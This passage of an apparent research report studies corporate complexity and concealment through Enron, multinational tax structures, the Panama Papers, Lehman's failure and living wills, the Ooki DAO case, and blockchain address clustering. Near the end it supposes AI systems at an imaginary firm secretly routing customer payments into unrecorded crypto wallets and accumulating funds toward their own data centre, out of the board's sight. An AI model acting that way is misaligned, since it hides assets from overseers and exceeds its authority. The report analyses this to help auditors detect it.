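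The filings did not disclose Fastow's earnings. They reported that Enron had bought investments from LJM2 for $76 million, but not that it had sold them to LJM2 the year before. They also omitted the $82 million that two Raptors had paid LJM2 before they began hedging. From mid-2000 the notes to the accounts called the partnerships only "the Related Party". CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) reports the investigators' finding that managers had worked hard to tell shareholders as little as possible. Even with months of access to Enron's records, the investigators could not tell which deals some of the notes described.

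The clearest public warning about Enron was in its proxy statement, which showed that the chief financial officer was on both sides of very large deals. A map of Enron's subsidiaries would have been less useful. Chewco, the LJM partnerships and the Raptors were all outside the consolidated group, because Enron had set them up to be treated as independent. They also appeared over three years, so there was no sudden increase in new entities.

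### Complexity and tax

Among companies generally, complexity is often connected with tax planning. Lewellen and Robinson (2013), in *Internal Ownership Structures of Multinational Firms*, used confidential government data on 1,352 American multinationals and their 47,965 foreign subsidiaries from four years between 1994 and 2009. They called a multinational complex if any of its foreign subsidiaries owned another. About half were complex, and in those an average of 42 percent of foreign subsidiaries belonged to such ownership chains.

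They then examined which subsidiaries owned others and which pairs of countries had ownership links. Subsidiaries that owned others had lower tax rates and more retained profit. A link between two countries was more likely if the lower company faced the higher tax rate. This fits a strategy of sending royalties and interest up the chain, which moves profit from a high-tax country to a low-tax one.

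Tax was only one influence. Links were also more common between countries with a shared language or an investment treaty, and companies seemed to use chains to limit their exposure to outside partners. The study examines why groups choose their structures, but it does not measure how much tax a complex structure saves, and its correlations do not show that any company broke the law.

Size, age, industry and diversification together explained at most 38 percent of the variation in complexity. An outsider who compared groups of similar size and industry would therefore find many whose structures looked unexplained, even if nobody was hiding anything.

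Huesecken and Overesch come closer to estimating the tax saved. They studied 136 multinationals whose advance tax rulings from Luxembourg became public in the LuxLeaks disclosures. Many of these rulings approved complex structures that left almost no tax to pay in Luxembourg. After the rulings took effect, the companies' effective tax rates fell by four percentage points relative to a control group.

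The companies that asked for rulings may have been the most aggressive ones, so their tax rates might have fallen anyway. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing these companies with similar ones. The study also measures the combined effect of a ruling and the structure it approved, so it cannot isolate the effect of extra layers of subsidiaries.

### Secret companies and share prices

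The Panama Papers let researchers study entities that companies had kept out of public view. O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2016), in *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, identified 338 listed companies with links to Mossack Fonseca's offshore entities. Around the time of the leak, these companies lost 0.9 percent of their market value relative to other companies, or $174 billion in total.

The share prices also gave some evidence of whom the secrecy was meant to deceive. Exposure would cost shareholders money if their company had used a secret entity to pay bribes or evade tax, but it should help them if managers had used one to steal from the company. In a summary of the final results, O'Donovan and colleagues report larger losses at companies that avoided more tax or did business in countries seen as corrupt. Weakly governed companies benefited from the leak, which suggests that some of their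 secrets had been kept from shareholders.

According to an earlier draft, O'Donovan and colleagues found the links by searching the leaked files for the companies' subsidiaries and directors, including directors of subsidiaries, so some matches might involve a director's private affairs. The companies with links were larger and more international than average, but the result held when the researchers compared them with similar companies. Companies with publicly known subsidiaries in tax havens but no link to the leak lost less, so investors were reacting to more than the presence of a haven subsidiary.

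The fall in share prices reflects investors' expectations and doesn't prove guilt. Some of it may also reflect expected fines for past conduct. The study compares companies with and without secret entities, rather than simple and complex groups.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that the exposed companies went on to avoid less tax, but the companies in Bilicka and Traini's study did not. Their study covers a longer series of leaks, from 2013 to 2021, with more than 800,000 offshore entities, and may measure tax avoidance differently, so neither study settles whether exposure reduces tax avoidance.

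### Complexity and losses at banks

The best evidence that complexity can cause trouble comes from American banks. Between 1996 and 1999, regulators relaxed limits on banks' activities outside banking. Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang (2021), in *Business complexity and risk management*, used this change as a natural experiment to study operational losses. These losses come from failures of staff, systems or internal procedures, or from outside events, and include losses from internal fraud and market malpractice.

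In the 2016 draft, Chernobai and colleagues found that these losses became more frequent and larger as banks became more complex. The increase was strongest at banks that the old limits had restricted, especially those that already had a securities subsidiary. The published study also compares these banks with financial companies that the limits had never covered, which makes a general trend in finance a less likely explanation.

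But *Business Complexity and Risk Management* defines complexity as activities outside traditional banking, not the number of legal entities. A bank that moves into share trading may suffer more losses because share trading is risky, regardless of how many subsidiaries it has. Operational losses also include accidents and computer failures, so they can rise without any increase in misconduct.

In *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk*, Correa and Goldberg explain why complexity could either raise or lower a bank's risk. Complexity may make managers harder to supervise, but a varied group can also spread its risks and move cash to where it is needed. They suggest that the balance may depend on how well the bank is governed.

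### Which causes which

A link between complexity and misconduct has at least three possible explanations. Complexity may make misconduct easier, because directors and auditors cannot follow what is happening. People who are already breaking rules may create complex structures to hide their misconduct. Or large international companies may simply have more subsidiaries and more opportunities to break rules, without complexity causing misconduct or misconduct causing complexity.

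Enron fits both of the first two explanations. Managers created the Raptors to keep losses out of the accounts, and the complexity then helped them keep doing so, because many directors did not understand what they had approved. Internal documents can establish the order of events and sometimes the motive, which statistics on many companies rarely can. But one company cannot show how common the pattern is, and investigators obtained these documents only because Enron had collapsed.

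Comparing many companies at a single date cannot separate the three explanations. Adjusting for size and international reach helps with the third, but only as far as the researcher can measure them. Following the same companies over time removes the effect of differences between them that never change, but the results would still be misleading if a new finance chief brought in both a complicated structure and a fraud.

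The bank study is stronger because the change came from regulators and was not caused by fraud at any particular bank, although each bank could still choose how far to expand. The Panama leak also came from outside the companies, but it exposed their structures to the public without changing them. It is therefore good evidence on the value of secrecy but poor evidence on whether complexity leads to misconduct.

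A better test would use a rule that changed the number of legal entities in a corporate group without changing its business. Differences in how readily courts hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries might work, since they seem to affect how many entities groups create. But these differences also affect how much risk a parent is willing to take, so the test would be imperfect.

### Judging a single company

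An average difference between groups of companies may not be much use for judging any one of them. A fall of 0.9 percent is well within the ordinary movement of a single company's shares, so nobody could have used it to pick out the 338 companies. Raw counts of entities are not much better. Enron had 3,500 entities, but Toyota has had more than 2,000 subsidiaries.

The base rate, meaning how common misconduct is among all companies, limits how useful a warning sign can be. In the draft by O'Donovan and colleagues, about three-quarters of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies had subsidiaries in tax havens, and 84 companies, or 8.4 percent, had links to Mossack Fonseca's secret entities. Even if all 84 were among the roughly 750 companies with haven subsidiaries, learning that a large company has such a subsidiary would raise the probability of a link from 8.4 percent to at most 11.2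 percent.

Mossack Fonseca had only 5 to 10 percent of the market for shell companies, so the true share of companies with secret entities is probably higher. O'Donovan and colleagues estimate that it is between 14 and 29 percent of all listed companies, assuming each company uses only one provider. Whatever the true share, the warning sign is limited because a feature that three-quarters of companies have can raise the probability of anything by at most a third.

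Haven subsidiaries are rarer among listed companies as a whole, almost one in four of which has at least one. By the same calculation, knowing that a company has a haven subsidiary raises the probability of a link to Mossack Fonseca from 1.4 percent to about 6 percent at best. Part of that increase arises because companies with haven subsidiaries tend to be large, and an investigator could pick out large companies without looking at their subsidiaries.

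A rarer feature could be a better sign of misconduct, but only if it were much more common among offenders than among other companies. Leaving a significant subsidiary off Exhibit 21 is fairly rare, but companies that did so were only modestly more likely than others to have corrected their accounts.

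## Lehman Brothers and the rules that made banks map their own entities

Enron's managers used some of their entities to keep losses out of the accounts. Lehman Brothers, the New York investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, also had a very complicated structure, but mostly for ordinary reasons. When it failed, neither its managers nor the officials who replaced them could quickly tell which entity owned or owed what. Regulators then began requiring large banks to map their own entities.

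### How many entities Lehman had

Lehman Brothers is usually said to have had 2,985 entities in some 50 countries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) gives this count without a source or a date. Other counts range from 209 to more than 7,000.

Investment Office's *The Big Five* traces the figure of 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries to Lehman's 2007 annual report. That figure presumably leaves out small subsidiaries, as the rules for Exhibit 21 allow. *Resolution Authority*, by Lehman's bankruptcy lawyers Miller and Horwitz (2013), counts more than 6,000. *Corporate Structures, Transparency and Resolvability of Global Systemically Important Banks*, by Carmassi and Herring (2014), puts the number above 7,000. Both add that fewer than 1,000 were active, so dormant companies may explain much of the disagreement.

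Lehman's own figures were also inconsistent. In an internal overview from August 2007, Lehman Brothers reported more than 1,200 consolidated subsidiaries, but its approximate totals for three regions add up to 955. The page on Asia repeats the American list name for name. The European list includes nine offices of the main London company, apparently branches, which are not separate legal entities. The overview may have been a careless summary rather than the bank's best list, but it is a poor sign that nobody corrected it.

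### One business spread over many companies

Lehman organized its work by type of business and paid little attention to which of its companies did the work. A trader in New York could record a deal in the books of a Lehman company on another continent. According to Miller and Horwitz, most employees did not know which Lehman company employed them.

The parent company, Lehman Brothers Holdings, issued most of the group's unsecured debt and acted as the group's bank, collecting the subsidiaries' cash every night and sending out what they needed the next day. It also guaranteed some of their debts.

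In the imaginary group, suppose Shops ends the day with €5 million, which moves to Parent overnight. Shops then has a €5 million claim on Parent instead of the cash. This hardly matters on a normal morning, because Parent sends the money back. But if Parent goes bankrupt during the night, Shops cannot pay its suppliers and has to wait with Parent's other creditors.

Lehman's subsidiaries also shared computer systems. The group used about 2,700 programs and 26,666 servers, and the records of different subsidiaries were mixed together. All this was efficient while the group was solvent, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision described structures this complex as common among large international financial firms.

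### Why the insolvency took so long

Insolvency law deals with one legal entity at a time, so no court could take charge of Lehman as a whole. The parent filed for bankruptcy at about 2 a.m. on Monday, September 15, before it had sent most subsidiaries their cash for the day. Less than an hour later, a judge put the main London company into administration, a British insolvency procedure in which outside accountants take control.

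The accountants came from PwC. *Lehman finds itself down then out*, a news report from that month, records that no money had reached the overseas subsidiaries from New York, even for wages. PwC borrowed $100 million from a hedge fund to pay key staff and keep the London company running, according to IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big*.

The parent's bankruptcy then brought down other companies in the group. Some had lost their funding, and others were in default because the parent had guaranteed their debts. Trading partners cancelled derivatives contracts, of which Lehman had more than 900,000, and banks kept Lehman's deposits to cover what it owed them. Soon there were more than 80 insolvency proceedings in at least 16 jurisdictions, and more than 100 by 2013. Even within the United States, different laws applied to the parent, the brokerage, the two insured banks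 and the insurers.

The officials in charge of each company had a duty to that company's creditors, so if officials in London and New York both claimed the same money, neither side could give way just to speed things up.

They also lost much of the staff and data they needed. A week after the collapse, Barclays bought the North American investment banking business, and about 10,000 employees moved with it. The Japanese bank Nomura bought most of the business in Asia and continental Europe. To work out what each Lehman company owned, officials had to ask the buyers for the records. The London administrators had meanwhile shut down an important information system, which disrupted the rest of the network.

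Creditors' recoveries depended heavily on which Lehman company owed them money. By 2018, according to IFR, senior creditors of the London company had received about 140 percent of their claims, including interest. The parent's largest class of unsecured creditors had received about 45 percent, and those of the American brokerage about 40 percent. The London company's creditors did well partly because it had ample capital and held a lot of collateral when it failed. Many of its original creditors missed the gains because they had sold their claims to hedge funds early.

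The parent left bankruptcy protection in March 2012 and was due to start paying creditors that April, according to Reuters' *Unravelling Lehman Brothers*. Newell reported for the news service Octus that the London administration lasted 17 years. It had cost about £2 billion by 2018. ElevenFlo's *Lehman Brothers*, a case history on a bankruptcy website, describes the parent's court case as still open in early 2026.

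The number of entities was only one cause of the delay and losses. Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* traces much of the complexity to the derivatives contracts and cites an estimate that the sudden filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. Lehman's managers had avoided planning for bankruptcy because they feared that planning would help bring it about, and the firm hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before the filing. A bank with ten subsidiaries, the same contracts and no plan would also have failed badly. The thousands of dormant companies probably did much less harm than the shared cash, guarantees and computers.

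### Who could say which entity owed what

Nine weeks after the collapse, the administrator of four London subsidiaries complained that he still had no confirmation of what they owned. In January 2009 the parent's new managers gave the court a report, Lehman Brothers Holdings' *The State of the Estate* (2009), and warned that their information was incomplete and might be "materially deficient".

The firms handling Lehman's bankruptcy disagreed about who owned the cash. An early report by Alvarez & Marsal, the advisers running the parent company, left out $1.3 billion held at various Lehman entities because PwC said the money belonged to the London company.

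Lehman's parent company had reported debts of $611 billion, but creditors filed about 67,000 claims for more than $1 trillion. Guarantees may explain part of the gap, since they let a creditor claim the same debt from both the subsidiary and the parent. Lehman companies also had claims on one another. The American brokerage did not settle $38 billion of claims with its London and Japanese affiliates until January 2015, according to ElevenFlo's *Lehman Brothers Inc*.

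Lehman had accounting records for its separate companies. The officials used the balances from the last time Lehman had closed its books to settle many of the debts between them, and valued trades at end-of-day market prices. So the managers could probably have said what each company owed at the end of the last accounting period, but they apparently could not produce a reliable figure for the night of the collapse. Afterwards, the systems that might have produced one no longer worked together.

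Lehman was not always open about its finances. Miller and Horwitz note that its debts often exceeded 40 times its equity and could reach 60 times between reporting dates, when investors were not looking at new accounts. But the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision attributes the group's structure to the ordinary aims of raising returns, complying with legal and tax rules, and managing risk. An outsider who saw thousands of subsidiaries in 2008 could have guessed correctly that the people in charge had no clear view of the group's structure, but would have been wrong to infer that somebody was hiding it from them.

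### Living wills

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommended in 2010 that supervisors encourage banks to simplify structures that were too complex to wind up in an orderly way. It also wanted them to consider whether each structure existed for regulatory, tax or historical reasons.

The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act that year. Section 165(d) requires large banking groups to write resolution plans, commonly known as living wills, for their own rapid and orderly bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plans.

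A bank must first identify its main businesses and its critical operations, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. It must then show which material entities, the ones significant to that work, carry them out. The rule also requires the owner, location and key managers of each material entity. If a bank processes payments for other banks, for example, the plan should show which company holds the contracts, which employs the staff and which owns the software. The bank can then arrange to keep the staff and software available if the parent fails.

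Under guidance from 2019, the eight largest American banks should adopt criteria for deciding which entities they need. The criteria should match entities to businesses, make parts of the group easier to sell and keep redundant or dormant entities to a minimum. Banks are supposed to apply the criteria whenever they create or reorganize an entity and when they write the plan.

If the two agencies agree that a plan is not credible, they can demand a better one and then restrict the bank's growth or activities. In August 2014 they rejected the plans of 11 banks, partly over complexity. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities or acquiring nonbank subsidiaries. The bank had not corrected earlier faults in its criteria for legal entities and its arrangements for shared services. They lifted the ban the following April, after the bank submitted a revised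 plan.

Recent reviews have been milder. The FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026) reports no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 resolution plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. Sanneh's *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency in it or in 14 others.

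These results are weak evidence that the plans would work, because none of the eight largest American banks has had to use one. When Credit Suisse was close to failure in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over instead of carrying out its resolution plan.

The law firm Freshfields notes that regulators are not currently revising the section 165(d) rules. But the FDIC wants to loosen a separate rule that requires plans from the insured bank inside each group. In June 2026 it proposed raising the size threshold for filing these plans from $50 billion to $100 billion (Roland, 2026, *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements*). The eight largest groups alternate between the two kinds of plan from year to year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm.

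The proposal would also remove more than half of the required content, along with the FDIC's judgments of whether a plan is credible and the public section, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions*. Banks would still have to provide basic information about their structure. Sanneh's *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (2026) reports that the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, wants fewer long narratives and faster access to operational data when a bank fails. Faster access would address one of the worst problems at Lehman, but outsiders would learn less. The public sections already contained little new information, because the early guidance let banks limit them to what was already public.

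### Whether banks became simpler

In *The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks*, Carmassi and Herring (2016) counted the majority-owned subsidiaries of 29 banks that regulators consider important to the world financial system. The table shows the average and some of the largest changes.

| Bank | November 2007 | December 2011 | December 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 29 | 729 | 1,078 | 1,002 |
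| Citigroup | 2,374 | 3,490 | 1,997 |
| Wells Fargo | 910 | 1,890 | 1,570 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 829 | 972 | 1,246 |
| BNP Paribas | 1,163 | 2,936 | 2,460 |
| HSBC | 1,182 | 1,799 | 2,348 |

The average number of subsidiaries fell after 2011, but in 2013 it was still more than a third higher than before the crisis. Citigroup lost a third of its subsidiaries in 2012, the year large American banks first filed living wills, while HSBC and JPMorgan Chase had more at the end of the period than in 2011. Carmassi and Herring think regulation and market pressure may both have contributed to the decline, and warn that it might not last.

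Large mergers explained growth in the number of subsidiaries better than growth in a bank's assets did. Wells Fargo went from 838 subsidiaries at the end of 2008 to 2,646 a year later, after taking over its rival Wachovia. An outsider watching only the count would have seen more than 1,800 new subsidiaries, though most had probably already existed under another owner.

The Center for Financial Stability's *Brief on "The Intrafirm Complexity of Systemically Important Financial Institutions"* (2015) summarizes a study that also found complexity falling between 2011 and 2013. But a group can close many subsidiaries and still have long chains of ownership. The number of ownership layers between an American bank's top company and its banking subsidiaries grew from three in 1990 to an average of five in 2014. Thomas takes these figures from a New York Federal Reserve study that used the central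 bank's own records.

These data end too early to show the full effect of living wills, and they include no comparable banks that were exempt from the rules. The rules clearly made banks document their structures. They may also have led some banks to simplify, as the action against Wells Fargo was meant to do, but the counts don't show how much of any change came from the rules rather than from asset sales and the end of crisis mergers.

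Documenting a bank's subsidiaries was useful even if the bank didn't reduce their number. Carmassi and Herring found that most subsidiaries had negligible assets. In June 2014 Citigroup had 1,945 subsidiaries, of which only 31 were known to have assets above $10 billion. Closing a thousand empty companies would have cut the count by about half, but it would have helped an administrator less than a reliable record of which company employed the payments staff.

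### A register inside the organization

The bank rules show that a government can require an organization to link its entities to the work they do and to named managers, and can then check the result and impose penalties if it is inadequate. But the detailed mapping covers material entities, so a new shell company with little money could be left out, as it could from Exhibit 21. Roughly nine in ten of the entities in Lehman's 2007 overview were in its lowest tier, which was for small and unregulated companies.

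A fuller internal register would list every entity, whatever its size, with its owner, purpose, approval date, the person responsible, and any guarantees or debts within the group. In the imaginary group, the entry for Brands would record that it owns the trade names, that Shops pays it €10 million a year, and which executive is responsible for it. If that executive left, someone else would have to take over the entry or close the company.

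An auditor could take a sample of entries in the group's register and ask each responsible person what the company does and why the group still needs it. This would catch forgotten companies that are in the register, but not companies that nobody had entered. To find those, the auditor would have to check the register against records that its keepers do not control, such as bank payments, formation agents' invoices and official company registers.

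This test is easier than deciding whether a group is growing suspiciously fast. If Parent bought forty aircraft and formed forty companies to hold them, each company would have an entry in the register and an executive who could explain it. A single company that received Parent's money but had no entry would need investigating, even if the group had formed no others that year. The test would be much weaker if the same AI systems created the companies, kept the register and supplied the auditor with the payment records.

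## Ooki DAO: organizations and wallets outside company registers

A complete list of a group's companies would still miss money that no company holds. With cryptocurrency, people can own assets jointly, vote on how to spend them and run a business without registering anything. In August 2021 a small American company handed its trading business to such an organization, later called Ooki DAO. The US derivatives regulator sued Ooki DAO, which nobody represented in court, and won in 2023.

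### Wallets, smart contracts and DAOs

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that is stored on many computers and hard to alter. To use one, a person needs a crypto wallet, which is essentially a pair of linked codes. One code, the address, is public and works like an account number. The other, the private key, is secret, and anyone who has it can spend what is at the address. A program generates both codes in a fraction of a second, and the user doesn't need to give a name or go through a bank or official.

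A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out the terms of a deal automatically. For example, it might hold a borrower's deposit and sell the deposit if its value falls too close to the loan amount.

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) puts its rules into smart contracts. Its members vote with tokens, digital units they can usually buy and sell. At Ooki, voting power depended on how many tokens a person held. If Vega, from the imaginary group, held 30 percent of a DAO's tokens in ten wallets, she would look like ten small holders.

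### From a Delaware company to a DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned bZeroX, a Delaware company. From June 2019 it ran software on the Ethereum blockchain that let anyone with a wallet make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. The company did not check its customers' identities and advertised this as an advantage. Its administrator keys let Bean and Kistner change the software, pause trading and move customers' funds.

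On August 23, 2021, bZeroX gave the DAO the keys. From then on, changes required a vote. Members usually discussed a proposal on an online forum, sometimes held a trial vote, and then held a binding vote through a smart contract. Kistner told members on a public call that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders could do nothing "because we've given it all to the community." The business otherwise ran as before, and both founders kept tokens and voted.

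This account comes from *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, the founders' settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The founders neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFTC (2022) announced a $250,000 penalty for them and the company, and sued the DAO the same day.

In August 2021, the Delaware register listed no new entity, only an old company that no longer ran the business. But the public knew about the DAO because the founders had announced the move. The CFTC instead had difficulty finding someone to hold responsible.

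### Suing an organization without an address

The CFTC had to deliver its lawsuit papers to Ooki DAO but could find no address or officer for it. It sent the papers through the help chat on Ooki's website and posted them on the forum, where someone soon acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed what to do next. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected, arguing in part that a DAO is a technology, so suing it is like suing the internet.

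Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the objections in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued the company when it controlled the keys, and that the token holders now controlled them. California law recognizes an unincorporated association when people share a purpose, act under a common name, and should in fairness be treated as a legal entity. Ooki's token holders shared the purpose of governing the DAO. Fairness required treating them as an entity because the business was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible." Even holders who never voted seemed to count as members.

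At a hearing about two weeks before the ruling, the CFTC said that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, and the judge ordered the agency to serve them too. The CFTC already knew their names from the company they had owned. If Ooki had started as a DAO with anonymous founders, the CFTC might have had nobody to serve in person.

No member came forward to defend the DAO. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, the lawyer Jason Civalleri explains that anyone who appeared in court would have been identified as a member and might then have been personally liable. On June 8, 2023, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the absent DAO. Its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* imposed a penalty of $643,542 for three violations, banned further ones and ordered the website shut down. The court held that Ooki DAO, as an unincorporated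 association, was a "person" that could be liable under the Commodity Exchange Act.

The decision is a weak precedent, although the CFTC called it precedent-setting. The judge assumed that the regulator's well-pleaded allegations were true and adopted no findings of fact. The outside groups contested the law but hardly addressed the facts. In an earlier dissent published by the CFTC, one of its commissioners supported the charges over the company's conduct but objected to suing the DAO as an unincorporated association.

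The ruling gave Ooki DAO the duties of a legal entity without the limited liability that comes with forming a company. The columnist Matt Levine gave a similar reason for suggesting that DAOs might be "just the worst of all worlds" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

### A public record without names

The Ethereum blockchain records the time, amount and both addresses of every payment, but no names. Companies House, the UK company register, does publish the names of a company's directors, though not the company's payments.

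The number of addresses also means very little, because generating a wallet is free and using it costs only a transaction fee. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the median cost of posting one review of an AI agent at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on two cheaper blockchains. At the Ethereum price, someone could post a review from each of forty wallets for a total of $2.20, whereas forty British companies would need at least one director with a verified identity.

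People and businesses also have ordinary reasons to use many addresses. Bitcoin software often creates a new address for each payment received, and cryptocurrency exchanges give customers separate deposit addresses. Analysts therefore try to work out which addresses have the same controller before they count anything.

### Grouping wallets under one controller

Common spending is the best-known clue that Bitcoin addresses share an owner. Suppose Vega has 0.6 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and wants to send 1 bitcoin to a supplier at address C. She has to combine the two amounts in one transaction and sign with both keys, so an analyst can infer that A and B belong to the same person. If a later transaction spends from both B and D, the analyst can add D to the group. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) examined Bitcoin's first seven years and found simple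 rules like this very effective. Such rules fail when strangers deliberately combine their payments to confuse analysts.

Vega's transaction also leaves about 0.1 bitcoin in change, which her software sends to a new address, E. If the analyst can tell that E received the change and C the payment, E can be added to the group. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested clues for recognizing change on transactions whose change address was already known. For each transaction, a clue gave a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

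| Clue | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other amount is round (ends in at least two zeros) | 46.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| The address has the same format as the sender's | 23.7% | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| The next transaction has the same time-lock setting | 30.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| The next transaction has the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 31.3% |

Even with the best clues, a long chain of links is risky. If each link has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a forty-link chain has about a one in three chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). One false link can merge two strangers' entire groups of addresses, much as a false match between company records can add forty unrelated subsidiaries.

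An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from a single address, so analysts can't use common spending to link addresses there. They look instead for shared funding, matching timing and reused code. A new wallet usually needs a little ether, Ethereum's currency, to pay its first fee. If one wallet sends the same small amount to forty new ones within ten minutes, and each of the forty then sets up an identical smart contract, the forty probably have a single controller.

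Each of these clues can mislead. If the money came from an exchange, the forty wallets could belong to forty customers making withdrawals. Programmers also copy one another's smart contracts. Ooki's voting contract was a modified copy of one from Compound, a separate project, so matching code could have linked two unrelated organizations. A service that opens wallets for its customers might fund them all from one source at the same time and use the same code for each. An analyst who counted these as three independent clues would make the same mistake that investigators can make with company formation agents. The error rates in the table are for Bitcoin, so they don't measure how often Ethereum analysts are wrong.

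Grouping addresses also doesn't identify their owner. An analyst still needs a name from another source, such as the identity documents an exchange holds for a customer who moved money into one of the wallets.

### Laws that bring DAOs into registers

Some governments have tried to bring DAOs into company registers by offering them limited liability, as Wyoming did in 2021. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, a DAO can become a limited liability company if it has a registered agent in the state, shows in its name that it is a DAO, and files a public identifier for each smart contract that runs it. Its members can manage it themselves, or they can leave management to the smart contracts if the code can be updated.

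Few DAOs have registered with a state. HSF Kramer's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* (2022) counted 466 registrations in Wyoming by July 2022, 49 under a similar law in Vermont and fewer than five in Tennessee. None of the best-known DAOs had registered in Wyoming. Cowboy State Daily's *Ambiguous Federal Regs On Digital An Opportunity For Wyoming, Says State Senator* (2023) put Wyoming's total at nearly 500. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025) recorded 472 active DAOs, almost the same number as in 2022. Dissolutions had risen at the end of 2024, probably because of uncertainty over the Corporate Transparency Act, and new registrations had since picked up.

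Registration may not reveal who owns a DAO either. State officials raised concerns with the Wyoming committee about how registered agents record ownership, especially when the owner gives only a digital address. Members also have no right to inspect records or demand information already on a public blockchain. To find it there, a member would need to know which addresses belong to the DAO, but the law requires the DAO to identify only the smart contracts that run it, not every wallet that holds its money.

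In July 2024, Wyoming added a second legal form for DAOs, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, which requires at least 100 members. Unlock Blockchain reports that these associations may make profits if they put the money towards their purpose. *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Law* (2025), by Nouns DAO, one of the more prominent DAOs, describes its own move to the new form. The 2025 committee heard that there was strong interest but also confusion about the rules. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments*, since July 2026 an association that falls below 100 members can automatically become an ordinary nonprofit association.

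The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022. The text on PacLII, a database of Pacific island law, names a single company as the registered agent. In Virginia, a DAO bill failed in 2023 and the governor vetoed another in 2025, according to the state's Division of Legislative Services.

### Wallets for AI agents

AI agents can use wallets as easily as people can. The agent Manfred, for example, has both a wallet and a company. But the largest figures for AI agents on blockchains are counts of registrations, which are poor evidence of activity.

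Most come from ERC-8004, a standard introduced in January 2026 that lets anyone list an AI agent on a blockchain so that other agents can find and rate it. Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. An agent that is ready for use should have a valid description file and at least one declared service.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Registered in batches | Valid file and declared service |
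|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 48.3% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 7.8% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7 percent, met both conditions. On Ethereum, more than 13,000 registrations appeared on the first day, and 53 percent of the agents never had a description file. The reviews are also weak evidence of use, because Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as wallets acting in coordination. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a review of the field, cites another study that also found many registrations and little activity.

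Some of the bursts have innocent explanations. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. An outsider who saw only the registrations might have taken them for one organization's agents.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains in August. Its totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May figures, so the two studies probably count differently. The paper also measures payments through x402, which lets software pay for online services automatically. In 30 days, 16,892 buyers made 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each on average.

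Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that advertise tools for other software to use, to check whether the wallets were active. Between January and August, 445 of them made at least one successful transaction. These transactions are better evidence of activity than a registration is, but they are not better evidence of AI control, because transactions made by a person or a simple script could look the same on the blockchain.

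### Moving assets without forming a company

Suppose AI systems at Parent, the company at the top of the imaginary group, sell data to customers who pay in cryptocurrency. The systems could create a wallet, have some customers pay into it, and spend the money on computing power from any supplier that accepts cryptocurrency. They would not need a new company, director or bank account. Every payment would be public, but Parent's board would not know that the wallet was connected to Parent.

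The board would be more likely to notice if the money had first been in Parent's bank account, because the bank statements would show a transfer to an exchange and an auditor could ask where the cryptocurrency went. If customers paid the wallet directly, the auditor would have to notice that Parent had supplied data without recording any income for it.

The reasoning in the Ooki case also might not apply to such a wallet. An unincorporated association needs at least two persons who have joined by consent, and a wallet that only an AI system controls might have no such members. A court might treat the money as Parent's, but only if someone found it.

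A wallet cannot employ staff, hold a banking licence or appear in a land register as the owner of a building, and many suppliers will deal only with a legal entity. An AI system trying to acquire its own data centre would probably need a company eventually. Until then, it could accumulate money in any number of wallets without adding to the five companies in Parent's group.

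## Manfred and Delaware's proposal: AI agents that form and run companies

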